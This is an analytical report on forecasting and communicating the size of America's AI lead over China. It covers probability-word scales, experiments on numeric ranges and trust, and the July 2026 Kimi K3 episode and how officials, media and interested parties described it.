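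Longer training has produced similar or larger gains. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a training module that took less than an hour. Over four years of forecasting tournaments, it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent. However, Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that intelligence organisations adopted many of their standard methods without testing them, because respected insiders endorsed them, and that some of these methods may make analysis worse.

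### What makes AI leads harder to judge

The Canadian study could score only forecasts with clear outcomes, and few statements about AI leads have clear outcomes. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, the Chinese lag on Epoch AI's index fell from 7.1 months to 4.4 in a day. An analyst who had put the chance of a lag over six months at 80 percent would have scored 0.04 (lower is better) for the day before the release and 0.64 for the day of the release. A different index, or a different rule for deciding when two models are level, could reverse either result.

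Graders can also change the standard for a correct prediction. In 2025 the State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead* said that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". But State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded the prediction a hit because Kimi K3 had reached first place on Arena's leaderboard for web development. The grading note acknowledged that this was a lead on one task and not overall, so the prediction should have been a miss by the stricter standard.

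Analysts also get little feedback. Outsiders rarely find out how large the internal lead was, so they cannot learn from their mistakes about it. Forecasts of the released lag are easier to check, but even monthly forecasts are slow to produce a useful record, because a year of them may depend on just three or four Chinese releases. Twelve correct forecasts may therefore reflect only a few independent judgements.

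In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) to forecast developments in AI, climate technology, weapons and other fields. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. On these questions, individual participants did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. This is a good reason to start from the trend, but trends can change, and the formula did well partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

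The participants underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts an 8.6 percent chance, to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad when they did, in July 2025. Across this and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not just pessimistic about technology in general.

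Even a careful extrapolation fails if the rate of progress changes. Epoch AI found that non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year on its index, while the frontier has gained 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. An analyst who extended the slower trend for a year would have underestimated the frontier's gain by 8 points.

People may also think a trend has broken when it is continuing. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had "reset the AI race overnight", after American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. But Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, noted that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the Chinese trend line. He guessed that the model was at least four months behind the closed frontier, and most likely six. The 4.4-month lag on the index was shorter than his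 best guess but above his minimum.

### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

The most detailed public record of forecasts for 2025 comes from a survey by the website AI Digest. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). They were hardly typical of the public, since half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

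| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software engineering | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
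| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were close on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Some respondents had ignored the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in hacking. The revenue forecasts were further off. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. The median forecasts were probably better than most of the individual ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, using the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts.

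The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time, but three questions are too few to show much. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category.

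Some other forecasts were too high. The AI Futures Project's scenario, AI 2027, contained many quantitative predictions. According to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress in 2025 was at about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

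In 2026 the error went the other way, and AI progressed faster than predicted. In January, Cotra listed ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of the year, giving five of them about an 80 percent chance and five harder ones about 20 percent. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by 13 August AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. Several systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though AI still seemed far from being able to plan a wedding. She was unsure about the prediction that AI would write a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal, because AI agents had proved new results but perhaps could not explain them well enough. Anyone who had learned from AI 2027 to expect slower progress than forecasters predicted would have been wrong in 2026.

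Very few forecasts about China's position have resolved, and most of those do not concern the lag in months. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, resolved as yes in May 2024. The community had put the chance of yes at 83 percent, which gives a Brier score of 0.03. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote a widely read series of essays on AI, had predicted that open models would fade. A commenter on the forum post *How did Leo do* judged this wrong because DeepSeek and Qwen models were only about three to six months behind the frontier, though other users disputed the verdict. If the commenter is right, Aschenbrenner overestimated the lead of the closed American models.

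The State of AI Report's record is longer but harder to interpret. Since 2018 it has graded 69 predictions about AI in general, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The predictions carry no probabilities, so nobody can calculate how well calibrated they were. A hit rate of 48 percent would be poor if the forecaster had considered them nearly certain, but excellent if the forecaster had considered them unlikely. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* gives an outside estimate, from the model GPT-5 Pro, that 3.1 of the ten predictions made in 2025 would come true. The State of AI Report counted two hits and five partial hits among them.

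The forecasting group Sentinel has published forecasts about catching up that others can score later. In April 2026 its forecasters expected an open-source model with the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos to arrive on 15 December on average, with a 90 percent range from May 2026 to May 2028. They later gave a 73 percent chance that a Chinese model would reach at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by March 2027. The second forecast is easier to grade because it depends on a numerical threshold, although Epoch AI sometimes revises its index enough to change whether a model near the threshold passes. The forecast will receive a Brier score of 0.07 if a Chinese model reaches 160 in time and 0.53 if none does.

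## How readers understand statements of probability

An accurate forecast can still mislead people who read its words differently from the person who wrote them. In March 1951, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that called a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the draft, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was surprised, because he and his staff had understood the odds to be much lower.

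Kent then asked the other board members what odds of an attack they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, so members had agreed on a phrase while meaning very different probabilities. Because no attack came, the same sentence would have a Brier score of 0.04 if it meant 20 percent and 0.64 if it meant 80 percent.

### Scales of words

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meaning of such phrases. They first assigned odds to 11 expressions, but decided that intelligence was rarely good enough to justify such fine distinctions. Their second scale had five steps. "Almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6, and "probable" meant 75, give or take about 12. "Chances about even" meant 50 and "probably not" meant 30, each give or take about 10. "Almost certainly not" meant 7, give or take about 5. They reserved "possible" for things that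 were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned phrases such as "serious possibility".

Kent never got the agencies to adopt the scale. He called his opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets liked phrases such as "may well" because such phrases let them hint at odds that the evidence did not support. Kent thought this was fudging, but he conceded their point that many readers are poets too and may miss a precise writer's meaning. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey of analysts and policy readers from the same period. They generally agreed on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but disagreed widely about other expressions.

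American intelligence agencies now have a common scale for likelihood. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts who express a likelihood in words to use one of two sets of terms.

| Term | Alternative term | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
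| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

A commentary in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls the scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and suggests that analysts seldom consult it. It argues that a customer sometimes needs to know only that something was "likely, and more than probable". But the directive treats "likely" and "probable" as synonyms, so a reader who knew the scale could not make sense of the distinction.

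Readers who learn one organisation's scale of probability terms may also misread another's, because the same probability can have a different name on each. NATO has a scale for intelligence reports, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, has its own.

| Chance | Kent | Directive 203 | NATO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | Almost certain | Very likely | Highly likely | Very likely |
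| 85% | Probable | Very likely | Likely | Likely |
| 62% | No term | Likely | Likely | About as likely as not |
| 15% | No term | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

### What a printed key does

IPCC reports include a key to their probability terms. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether the key works by showing 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the 2007 report. For each one, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the intended probability and the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with the sentence. Some saw only the words, others could also open the key at any time, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term.

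A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent, although the IPCC defines it as more than 90. When the text gave no numbers, the median reading of both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" was 33 percent. Compared with words alone, the key helped only a little, raising the share of volunteers' ranges for the four main terms that fell entirely within the IPCC's from 6 to 14 percent. Putting numbers in the text helped more, reducing the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53 to 41 percent.

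The wording of the sentences may have caused some of the confusion. Three of the six sentences that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained "not", as in a statement that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent. But the general pattern also appeared in a much larger study, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) says that people in every sample read the terms as closer to 50 percent than intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70 percent. Adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

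An organisation could instead set its ranges to match how readers already use the terms. Budescu and his colleagues derived new ranges from Americans' everyday use of the four terms and tested them on British and Australian answers. Only about 40 percent of the answers matched the new ranges, but that was more than the 26 percent that matched the IPCC's. Ho, Budescu and colleagues also found that readers understood scales built this way better than those used by American and British intelligence (*Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, 2017). However, ranges based on average usage leave few words for very high or very low chances, because average answers tend toward the middle.

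Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested Directive 203 on 924 members of the public, mostly Australians. Each participant read eight statements from American intelligence reports and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of what the authors meant. Wintle and colleagues then compared each participant's range with the directive's:

overlap = width of the part that both ranges share / width from the lowest to the highest end of either range

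For example, the directive's range for "very unlikely" is 5 to 20 percent. If a reader answers 1 to 15 percent, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53 percent.

| What participants saw | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the directive's range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words and a link to the key | 39% | 64% |
| Words and a pop-up with the range | 40% | 65% |
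| Words with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only 47 percent of the people who had the link to the key opened it, and on average they did so for two of the eight statements. Their overlap was 44 percent, still far below the result for brackets. People reading a long report for its conclusions may check a key even less often than people in an experiment.

### Numbers without words

If readers rely mostly on the numbers, an analyst may not need the words at all. Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested this in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* with 1,202 participants from Canada and the United States. Participants first saw NATO's scale, then read a fictional analyst's forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. Depending on the group, the forecast gave a word such as "likely", the word with its range of 60 to 90 percent, or the range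 alone.

Among participants who had seen the full scale, 40 percent of those who read only a word gave a best estimate inside NATO's range, compared with 69 percent of those who read the word with its range and 69 percent of those who read the range alone. Adding the word to the numbers therefore brought no benefit. A key without numbers produced somewhat less overlap with NATO's ranges (33 percent instead of 40) but no clear difference in best estimates.

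Participants who saw only words gave a median answer close to 50 percent for both "likely" and "unlikely", although they had just read the scale. In this group, 37 percent answered within a point of 50, compared with 6 percent of those who saw only numbers. Excluding the people who answered near 50 brought the medians back into the correct ranges, but words still produced less agreement than numbers.

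The numbers partly gave participants the answer, since anyone who read "60 to 90 percent" could repeat a figure from that range, although three in ten still answered outside it. These experiments show how well readers understand the probability a writer meant, but not whether they then make good use of it.

Readers may also think that the "60 to 90 percent" in brackets beside "likely" describes the analyst's uncertainty about this particular forecast, when it is a definition of the word. Budescu and colleagues recommend narrowing the range when the evidence allows, for example to "likely (80–90%)". In their experiment, the ranges readers gave for "very likely" averaged 11 percentage points when the printed range was narrow and 23 when it was wide. Mandel and Irwin would rather drop the words, so that any range could express only the analyst's uncertainty.

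### The case against numbers

Many intelligence officials still object to expressing probabilities as numbers. They usually argue that "70 percent" sounds like a calculation when it is only a judgement, and that leaders may act rashly because of this false precision. In a 2015 memo, the Defense Intelligence Agency told analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, drew testable predictions from the objection that numbers create an illusion of rigour. Numbers might make decision makers more willing to approve risky actions, lead them to give analysts' opinions too much weight, or make further information seem unnecessary. The researchers ran survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace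 for small tasks.

Respondents who saw numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather more information, which contradicted the fear of rash decisions. This may be because a number makes the chance of failure hard to overlook. In 2009, for example, General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success". The phrase would have been just as true if the chance of success had been 20 percent. But the experiments measured what people were willing to support, not whether they were right, and greater caution is not always better because delay can also do harm.

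The same study supports another objection, that some people reason badly in numbers. When respondents estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate respondents. This seems to conflict with evidence from forecasting tournaments, where rounding numbers into verbal categories made forecasts less accurate. Practice may explain the difference, because tournament forecasters answer many questions and find out how they did. Training may also reduce the problem, since two minutes of it significantly improved officials' performance in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*.

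Words can also influence decisions in ways the writer did not intend. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that verbal probabilities conveyed implicit recommendations more clearly than they conveyed probabilities, while numbers did the opposite. Wintle and colleagues cite a medical example in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of working as endorsed one whose effect was "quite uncertain", even though other people had assigned the two phrases the same probability. Similarly, "it is possible that China has caught up" and "it is doubtful that China has caught up" might describe the same odds but lead officials to different conclusions.

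Kent noticed a similar problem with low probabilities. A 30 percent chance of an attack is serious, but calling it "improbable" suggests that readers can ignore it.

### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

Officials may worry that the public will stop believing them if they admit how uncertain a figure is. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. The unemployment text put the number of jobless people in the UK at 1,484,000. Some readers also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

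Across the three topics, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. The drop with the range was not statistically significant. Trust in the writers did not fall with a range either, but it fell from 4.55 to 4.19 with the caveat. A second experiment again found that the caveat reduced trust in the number, but found no effect on trust in the source.

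Two later studies, in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, gave much the same result. Saying that the information was uncertain, without saying by how much, made it seem less trustworthy than giving a range did. This vague caveat reduced trust in the source in only one of the two studies. It may reduce trust more than a range does because readers are left to imagine how large the error could be.

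A range reassures some people but not others. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes studies of environmental health risks in which 25 to 49 percent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. The average reaction can therefore barely change even when people react in opposite ways.

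Readers may also pay little attention to how wide a range is. In the second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, some participants saw an unemployment range twice as wide as the original and others saw one half as wide, but these changes did not significantly affect how uncertain they thought the number was. They may not have known whether an error of 70,000 people was large or small.

### Probability and analytic confidence

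A probability is a judgement of how likely something is, and analytic confidence is how well founded that judgement is. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a Chinese company's unreleased model might also give it a 50 percent chance of beating the best American one, but with very low confidence.

The amount of evidence behind a probability affects what a decision maker should do next. Suppose two analysts each see a 70 percent chance that China's lag exceeds six months, but the first has results from ten benchmarks and the second from only one. A new round of tests might move the first analyst's estimate to 65 or 75 percent, and the second's to 30 or 95. An official who can wait a month for those tests has a much stronger reason to do so if relying on the second analyst's estimate.

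Under Directive 203, confidence can depend on the logic behind a judgement, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. The directive also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, "to avoid confusion". The sentence "We have high confidence that China will probably catch up" breaks this rule. A hurried reader might remember only "high confidence" and think China is almost certain to catch up.

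Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser use the 2003 invasion of Iraq to show why the distinction matters. American officials had given the impression that reliable intelligence showed Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction, but the judgement depended on circumstantial evidence and questionable informants. If this had been clearer, officials might still have thought the weapons programmes likely but might have found it harder to justify a war.

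There is less direct evidence that readers confuse probability with confidence than that they misread probability words. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, write that analysts and decision makers often struggle to define confidence. Some of the scales Kent criticised in 1964 combined the two ideas. Photo-interpreters, for instance, called an identification "probable" when the evidence for it was strong and the alternatives looked doubtful. Kent's own use of "possible" may have caused similar confusion. He meant that nobody could estimate the odds, but he admitted that many people took it to mean the odds were low.

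Many participants in Mandel and Irwin's experiment answered 50 percent, and Mandel and Irwin suspect that some people cannot translate probability words into numbers. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean "I don't know", but these participants do not seem to have felt unsure. If they had, they should have given wide ranges, and on average their ranges were narrower than other participants'. Among those who saw only words, a quarter of the people who answered 50 percent gave the same number for the lowest and highest values.

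### From the chance of an event to the size of a lead

Most of these experiments concern the chance of an event, such as an attack or a change in the climate, but a lead is a quantity, and uncertainty about it is expressed as a range. The experiments on trust did use quantities, but the unemployment range was only about 5 percent either side of the estimate. The 2026 estimates of America's lead over China ranged from two to nine months. Readers might trust a source less for giving a range that wide, or they might hardly notice the width.

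An analyst can turn a quantity into the chance of an event by choosing a threshold, but the choice affects the reader's impression. Suppose the best estimate of the lag is six months, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two months. The lag then has an 84 percent chance of exceeding four months and a 16 percent chance of exceeding eight. Under Directive 203, the analyst could write that the lag is "very likely" to exceed four months or "very unlikely" to exceed eight. Both statements are correct, but the first makes the lead sound secure and the second makes it sound small. None of the experiments above tested whether readers of either sentence would guess six months.

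A range for a lead can also mean several things. Epoch AI's range of 4.4 to 7.7 months showed how the Chinese lag rose and fell between January and August 2026. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 were a lag of four months in cybersecurity and six months overall. Readers could mistake either pair of numbers for a margin of error.

Even when readers know that a range is a margin of error, they may disagree about which part of it is most likely. Mandel and Irwin cite research by Dieckmann and colleagues in which people interpreted ranges in line with their existing views. If a report puts America's lead at "four to eight months", a reader who fears China's progress might assume the lead is close to four months, while one who is sure of America's strength might assume it is close to eight. In other work, Dieckmann and colleagues found that giving a best estimate along with the range reduced such differences.

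## Stating the size of an AI lead to officials and the public

In July 2026, Americans could read that China had erased the US lead in AI and, about a week later, that the United States was still ahead. Both claims were responses to Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Both were about AI as a whole, but the evidence for the first came mainly from votes on web pages and written answers, and the evidence for the second came from hacking tests.

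### The Kimi K3 episode

Moonshot AI released K3 on 16 July and acknowledged in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model's overall performance "still trails" that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 counted 30 on which K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

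On the day Kimi K3 was released, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that China "appears to be rapidly erasing" America's lead. The next day, Axios ran the headline "China just erased America's AI lead" and wrote that the lead was "gone". Its evidence was that K3 ranked first on Arena in front-end code, which produces the part of a website that users see, and ahead of Opus 4.8 in the broader text ranking. The Decoder gives the front-end ratings as 1,679 for K3 and 1,631 for Fable 5. By Arena's usual formula, that gap means K3 would win about 57 percent of votes against Fable 5.

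Axios also cited CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind, and suggested that this cushion "may have collapsed". Axios was comparing DeepSeek's lag on CAISI's benchmarks with voters' preferences for another company's model. On Epoch AI's index, which uses the same scale for both dates, China's lag fell by less than three months when K3 came out.

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the usual gap of six to eight months between US and Chinese models had closed to "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. On 22 July, Chow (2026), in the South China Morning Post's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, also wrote that the gap had shrunk from months to weeks, but quoted Fedasiuk as saying that he didn't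 think anybody truly knew what was going on. Chow disclosed that the newspaper's owner, Alibaba, had made one of the new models.

A lag of a few weeks fits one popular index, from Artificial Analysis, which ranked K3 between Fable 5, then 37 days old, and Opus 4.8, then 49 days old. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of that index, so it is a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general capability. The same method gave a much longer lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

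On 23 July, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI published a preliminary assessment of K3's cybersecurity abilities. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On a separate test of developing attacks, K3 reached the highest level in none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models reached it in 20 on average. The two bodies ran only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

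| What the testers measured | Kimi K3's position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end code, by votes | First, 48 points ahead of Fable 5 | The Decoder |
| Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind | scaling01 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind | scaling01 |
| Hardest FrontierMath problems | 39%, against almost 90% for some American models | The Decoder |
| Simulated network attack | Step 17 of 32, against 28.5 | UK AISI and CAISI |

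The gap in the cybersecurity results is too large to be chance. A model that reached the top level in 7 percent of such tasks on average would miss it in all 41 only about one time in 20, and the best American models succeeded almost half the time. But K3 may be unusually weak at cybersecurity. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained K3 largely on the outputs of Anthropic's models, whose filters block advanced hacking requests, so K3 would have had few answers to such requests to learn from. This explanation depends on an American accusation that China's Ministry of Commerce rejects, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026).

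Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, cited the assessment in public. *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, backed Lutnick and said that the panic over Kimi had to stop because American models were still ahead. According to *China blows past America on AI* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, the Commerce Department's position by 27 July was that the United States "still leads the AI race". This was probably true, since both broad indexes put American models ahead, but the cybersecurity results could not establish it or show the size of the overall lead.

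Experts also switched between claims about one ability and claims about overall capability. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), senior fellow Chris McGuire says that Moonshot claimed K3 was comparable to the best American models, and he responds by citing the joint assessment. But Moonshot had placed K3 behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

The comparisons also used different versions of the American models. The joint assessment tested American models with their filters off, as CAISI had done for GLM-5.2. In some of Moonshot's tests, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused, as happens for customers. A reader who mixed results from the two could easily misjudge how much K3 had closed the gap.

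Later overall assessments agreed that the lead had shrunk but not disappeared. Mowshowitz's median guess was a six-month lead. He thought K3 was closer in the later stages of training and further behind in pretraining, and he cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of about eight months for pretraining alone. In September, ABC News quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling the gap between the two countries' models "narrow and fragile".

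### The wording of official reports

CAISI discloses more uncertainty in its full reports than in their summaries. In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI wrote that the model lags "behind the frontier by about 8 months". "About" could mean seven to nine months or five to eleven. CAISI gave 95 percent intervals for the models' scores, in a chart and a table, but no range for the lag itself.

The sentence about the frontier also omits that CAISI compared publicly released models, a detail given in the chart's caption. An official who read only the key findings might think the eight months took unreleased American models into account. The same report also puts the American frontier's lead over the Chinese frontier at roughly eight months, so it is easy to confuse DeepSeek's lag with China's.

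Press reports removed more of the detail. Digital Watch's headline, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026), dropped the word "about" before "eight months". The article included it, but someone who read only the headline would have no reason to suspect a margin of error.

CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release, without attaching a percentage to "probably". American intelligence agencies use the word for chances of 55 to 80 percent, but CAISI is not an intelligence agency and may have meant something else. The word also applies only to GLM-5.2's rank among open-weight models. For the finding that implies a six-month lag, CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2's capabilities were "similar" to those of GPT-5.2, but did not define how close two models must be to count as similar.

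The error bars in the GLM-5.2 assessment are easy to misread. The summary chart's caption doesn't mention them, while the caption of a similar chart later on identifies them as 95 percent intervals. The bars for individual benchmarks show one standard error, which is about half as wide as a 95 percent interval. A reader who assumed that all the bars were 95 percent intervals would think the benchmark scores were about twice as precise as they are.

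On PortBench, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored 41.7 percent and 43.8 percent, with standard errors of 4.5 and 5.4 points. The difference is 2.1 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is √(4.5² + 5.4²), or about 7 points, so the test gives almost no evidence that either model is better.

Some official findings include no figure. CAISI summed up Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking by saying that it "still lags behind leading U.S. models", which would be true whether the lag was one month or twelve.

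Another problem is that the government can control what gets published. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Trump administration officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model reviews while they implemented an executive order. Senator Budd's office (2026) then wrote to the White House, asking it to let CAISI publish its research. CAISI released the GLM-5.2 and K3 assessments in July, but in August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, was still asking why officials had blocked reports.

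Accurate reports can mislead if officials choose which ones to release. Suppose CAISI found lags of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 months for five Chinese models, and officials released only the three longest. The published lags would average eight months, while all five average six. There is no public evidence that officials have selected results this way. CAISI could remove doubt about selection by announcing in advance which models it will test and when it will publish.

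### Who gains from a large or a small lead

The same speaker can use either a threatened lead or a secure one to support the same policy. On 17 July, Sacks, an AI investor as well as a White House adviser, called K3 "concerning" and blamed American restrictions, including the push for federal approval of new models. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, as reported in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). About a week later, he said that American models were still ahead, and further ahead if one counted what was in the laboratories, and that Trump's light regulation was working. A country can be ahead and still risk losing its lead, so the two positions are compatible. But if both support lighter rules, the argument for those rules depends little on the size of the lead.

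Sacks's reference to unreleased models also shows how useful it is for a speaker to cite an internal lead, because outsiders cannot check it. Moonshot presumably had better models in development too.

Companies that sell closed models may gain from a small stated lead if it prompts restrictions on cheaper rivals. TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported that lobbyists were urging Washington to treat open models as a security threat. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. The accusation may well be right, but it also supports measures that would help Anthropic commercially.

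People can use a small lead to argue for or against export controls on chips. If Chinese companies narrowed the gap by using smuggled chips, governments have a reason to enforce the controls better. If they did it without smuggled chips, critics can say that the controls failed. Writers therefore need to state the size of the lead separately from any explanation of it, or readers who reject the explanation may also reject the figure.

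Companies that use or build on open models have an interest in avoiding restrictions, but they can cite the same small lead as supporters of restrictions. The Washington Examiner piece, which argued against limiting open models, had a headline saying that China "blows past America", but its first paragraph said only that Beijing was "closing the gap quickly".

Officials gain from a large lead when they can take credit for it. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, after CAISI compared DeepSeek with American models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that DeepSeek "lags far behind" and thanked Trump for his AI Action Plan. The plan was about two months old, so it can't have had much effect on the models CAISI tested.

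Legislators who want the government to act have a reason to emphasise a small lead. Khanna wrote that Chinese models were "potentially only 3-6 months behind" when he pressed the Commerce Department to appoint a permanent director for CAISI. Cotton (2026), a Republican senator, accepted that the United States leads in the most advanced closed models but warned of "alarming gaps" as American companies came to rely on Chinese models.

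Chinese state media gain from a small American lead because it suggests that American pressure has failed. China Daily's October article on the narrowing gap is one example. Sputnik's *Reported US Push Against Chinese AI Reflects Anxiety* (2026), from a Russian state outlet but tagged with the name of China's Global Times, presents possible American restrictions as a sign of fear about lost supremacy. On this reading, almost any American response to Chinese AI would confirm that China was catching up.

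Investors have a financial interest in how the lead is described. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index heavy in technology companies, fell 1.4 percent on 17 July, and K3 added to a sell-off already in progress, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Owners of American AI shares would have preferred to hear that the lead was safe, while Moonshot's investors stood to gain from reports that it was not. Mowshowitz cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot planned to sell shares to the public in Hong Kong within six months.

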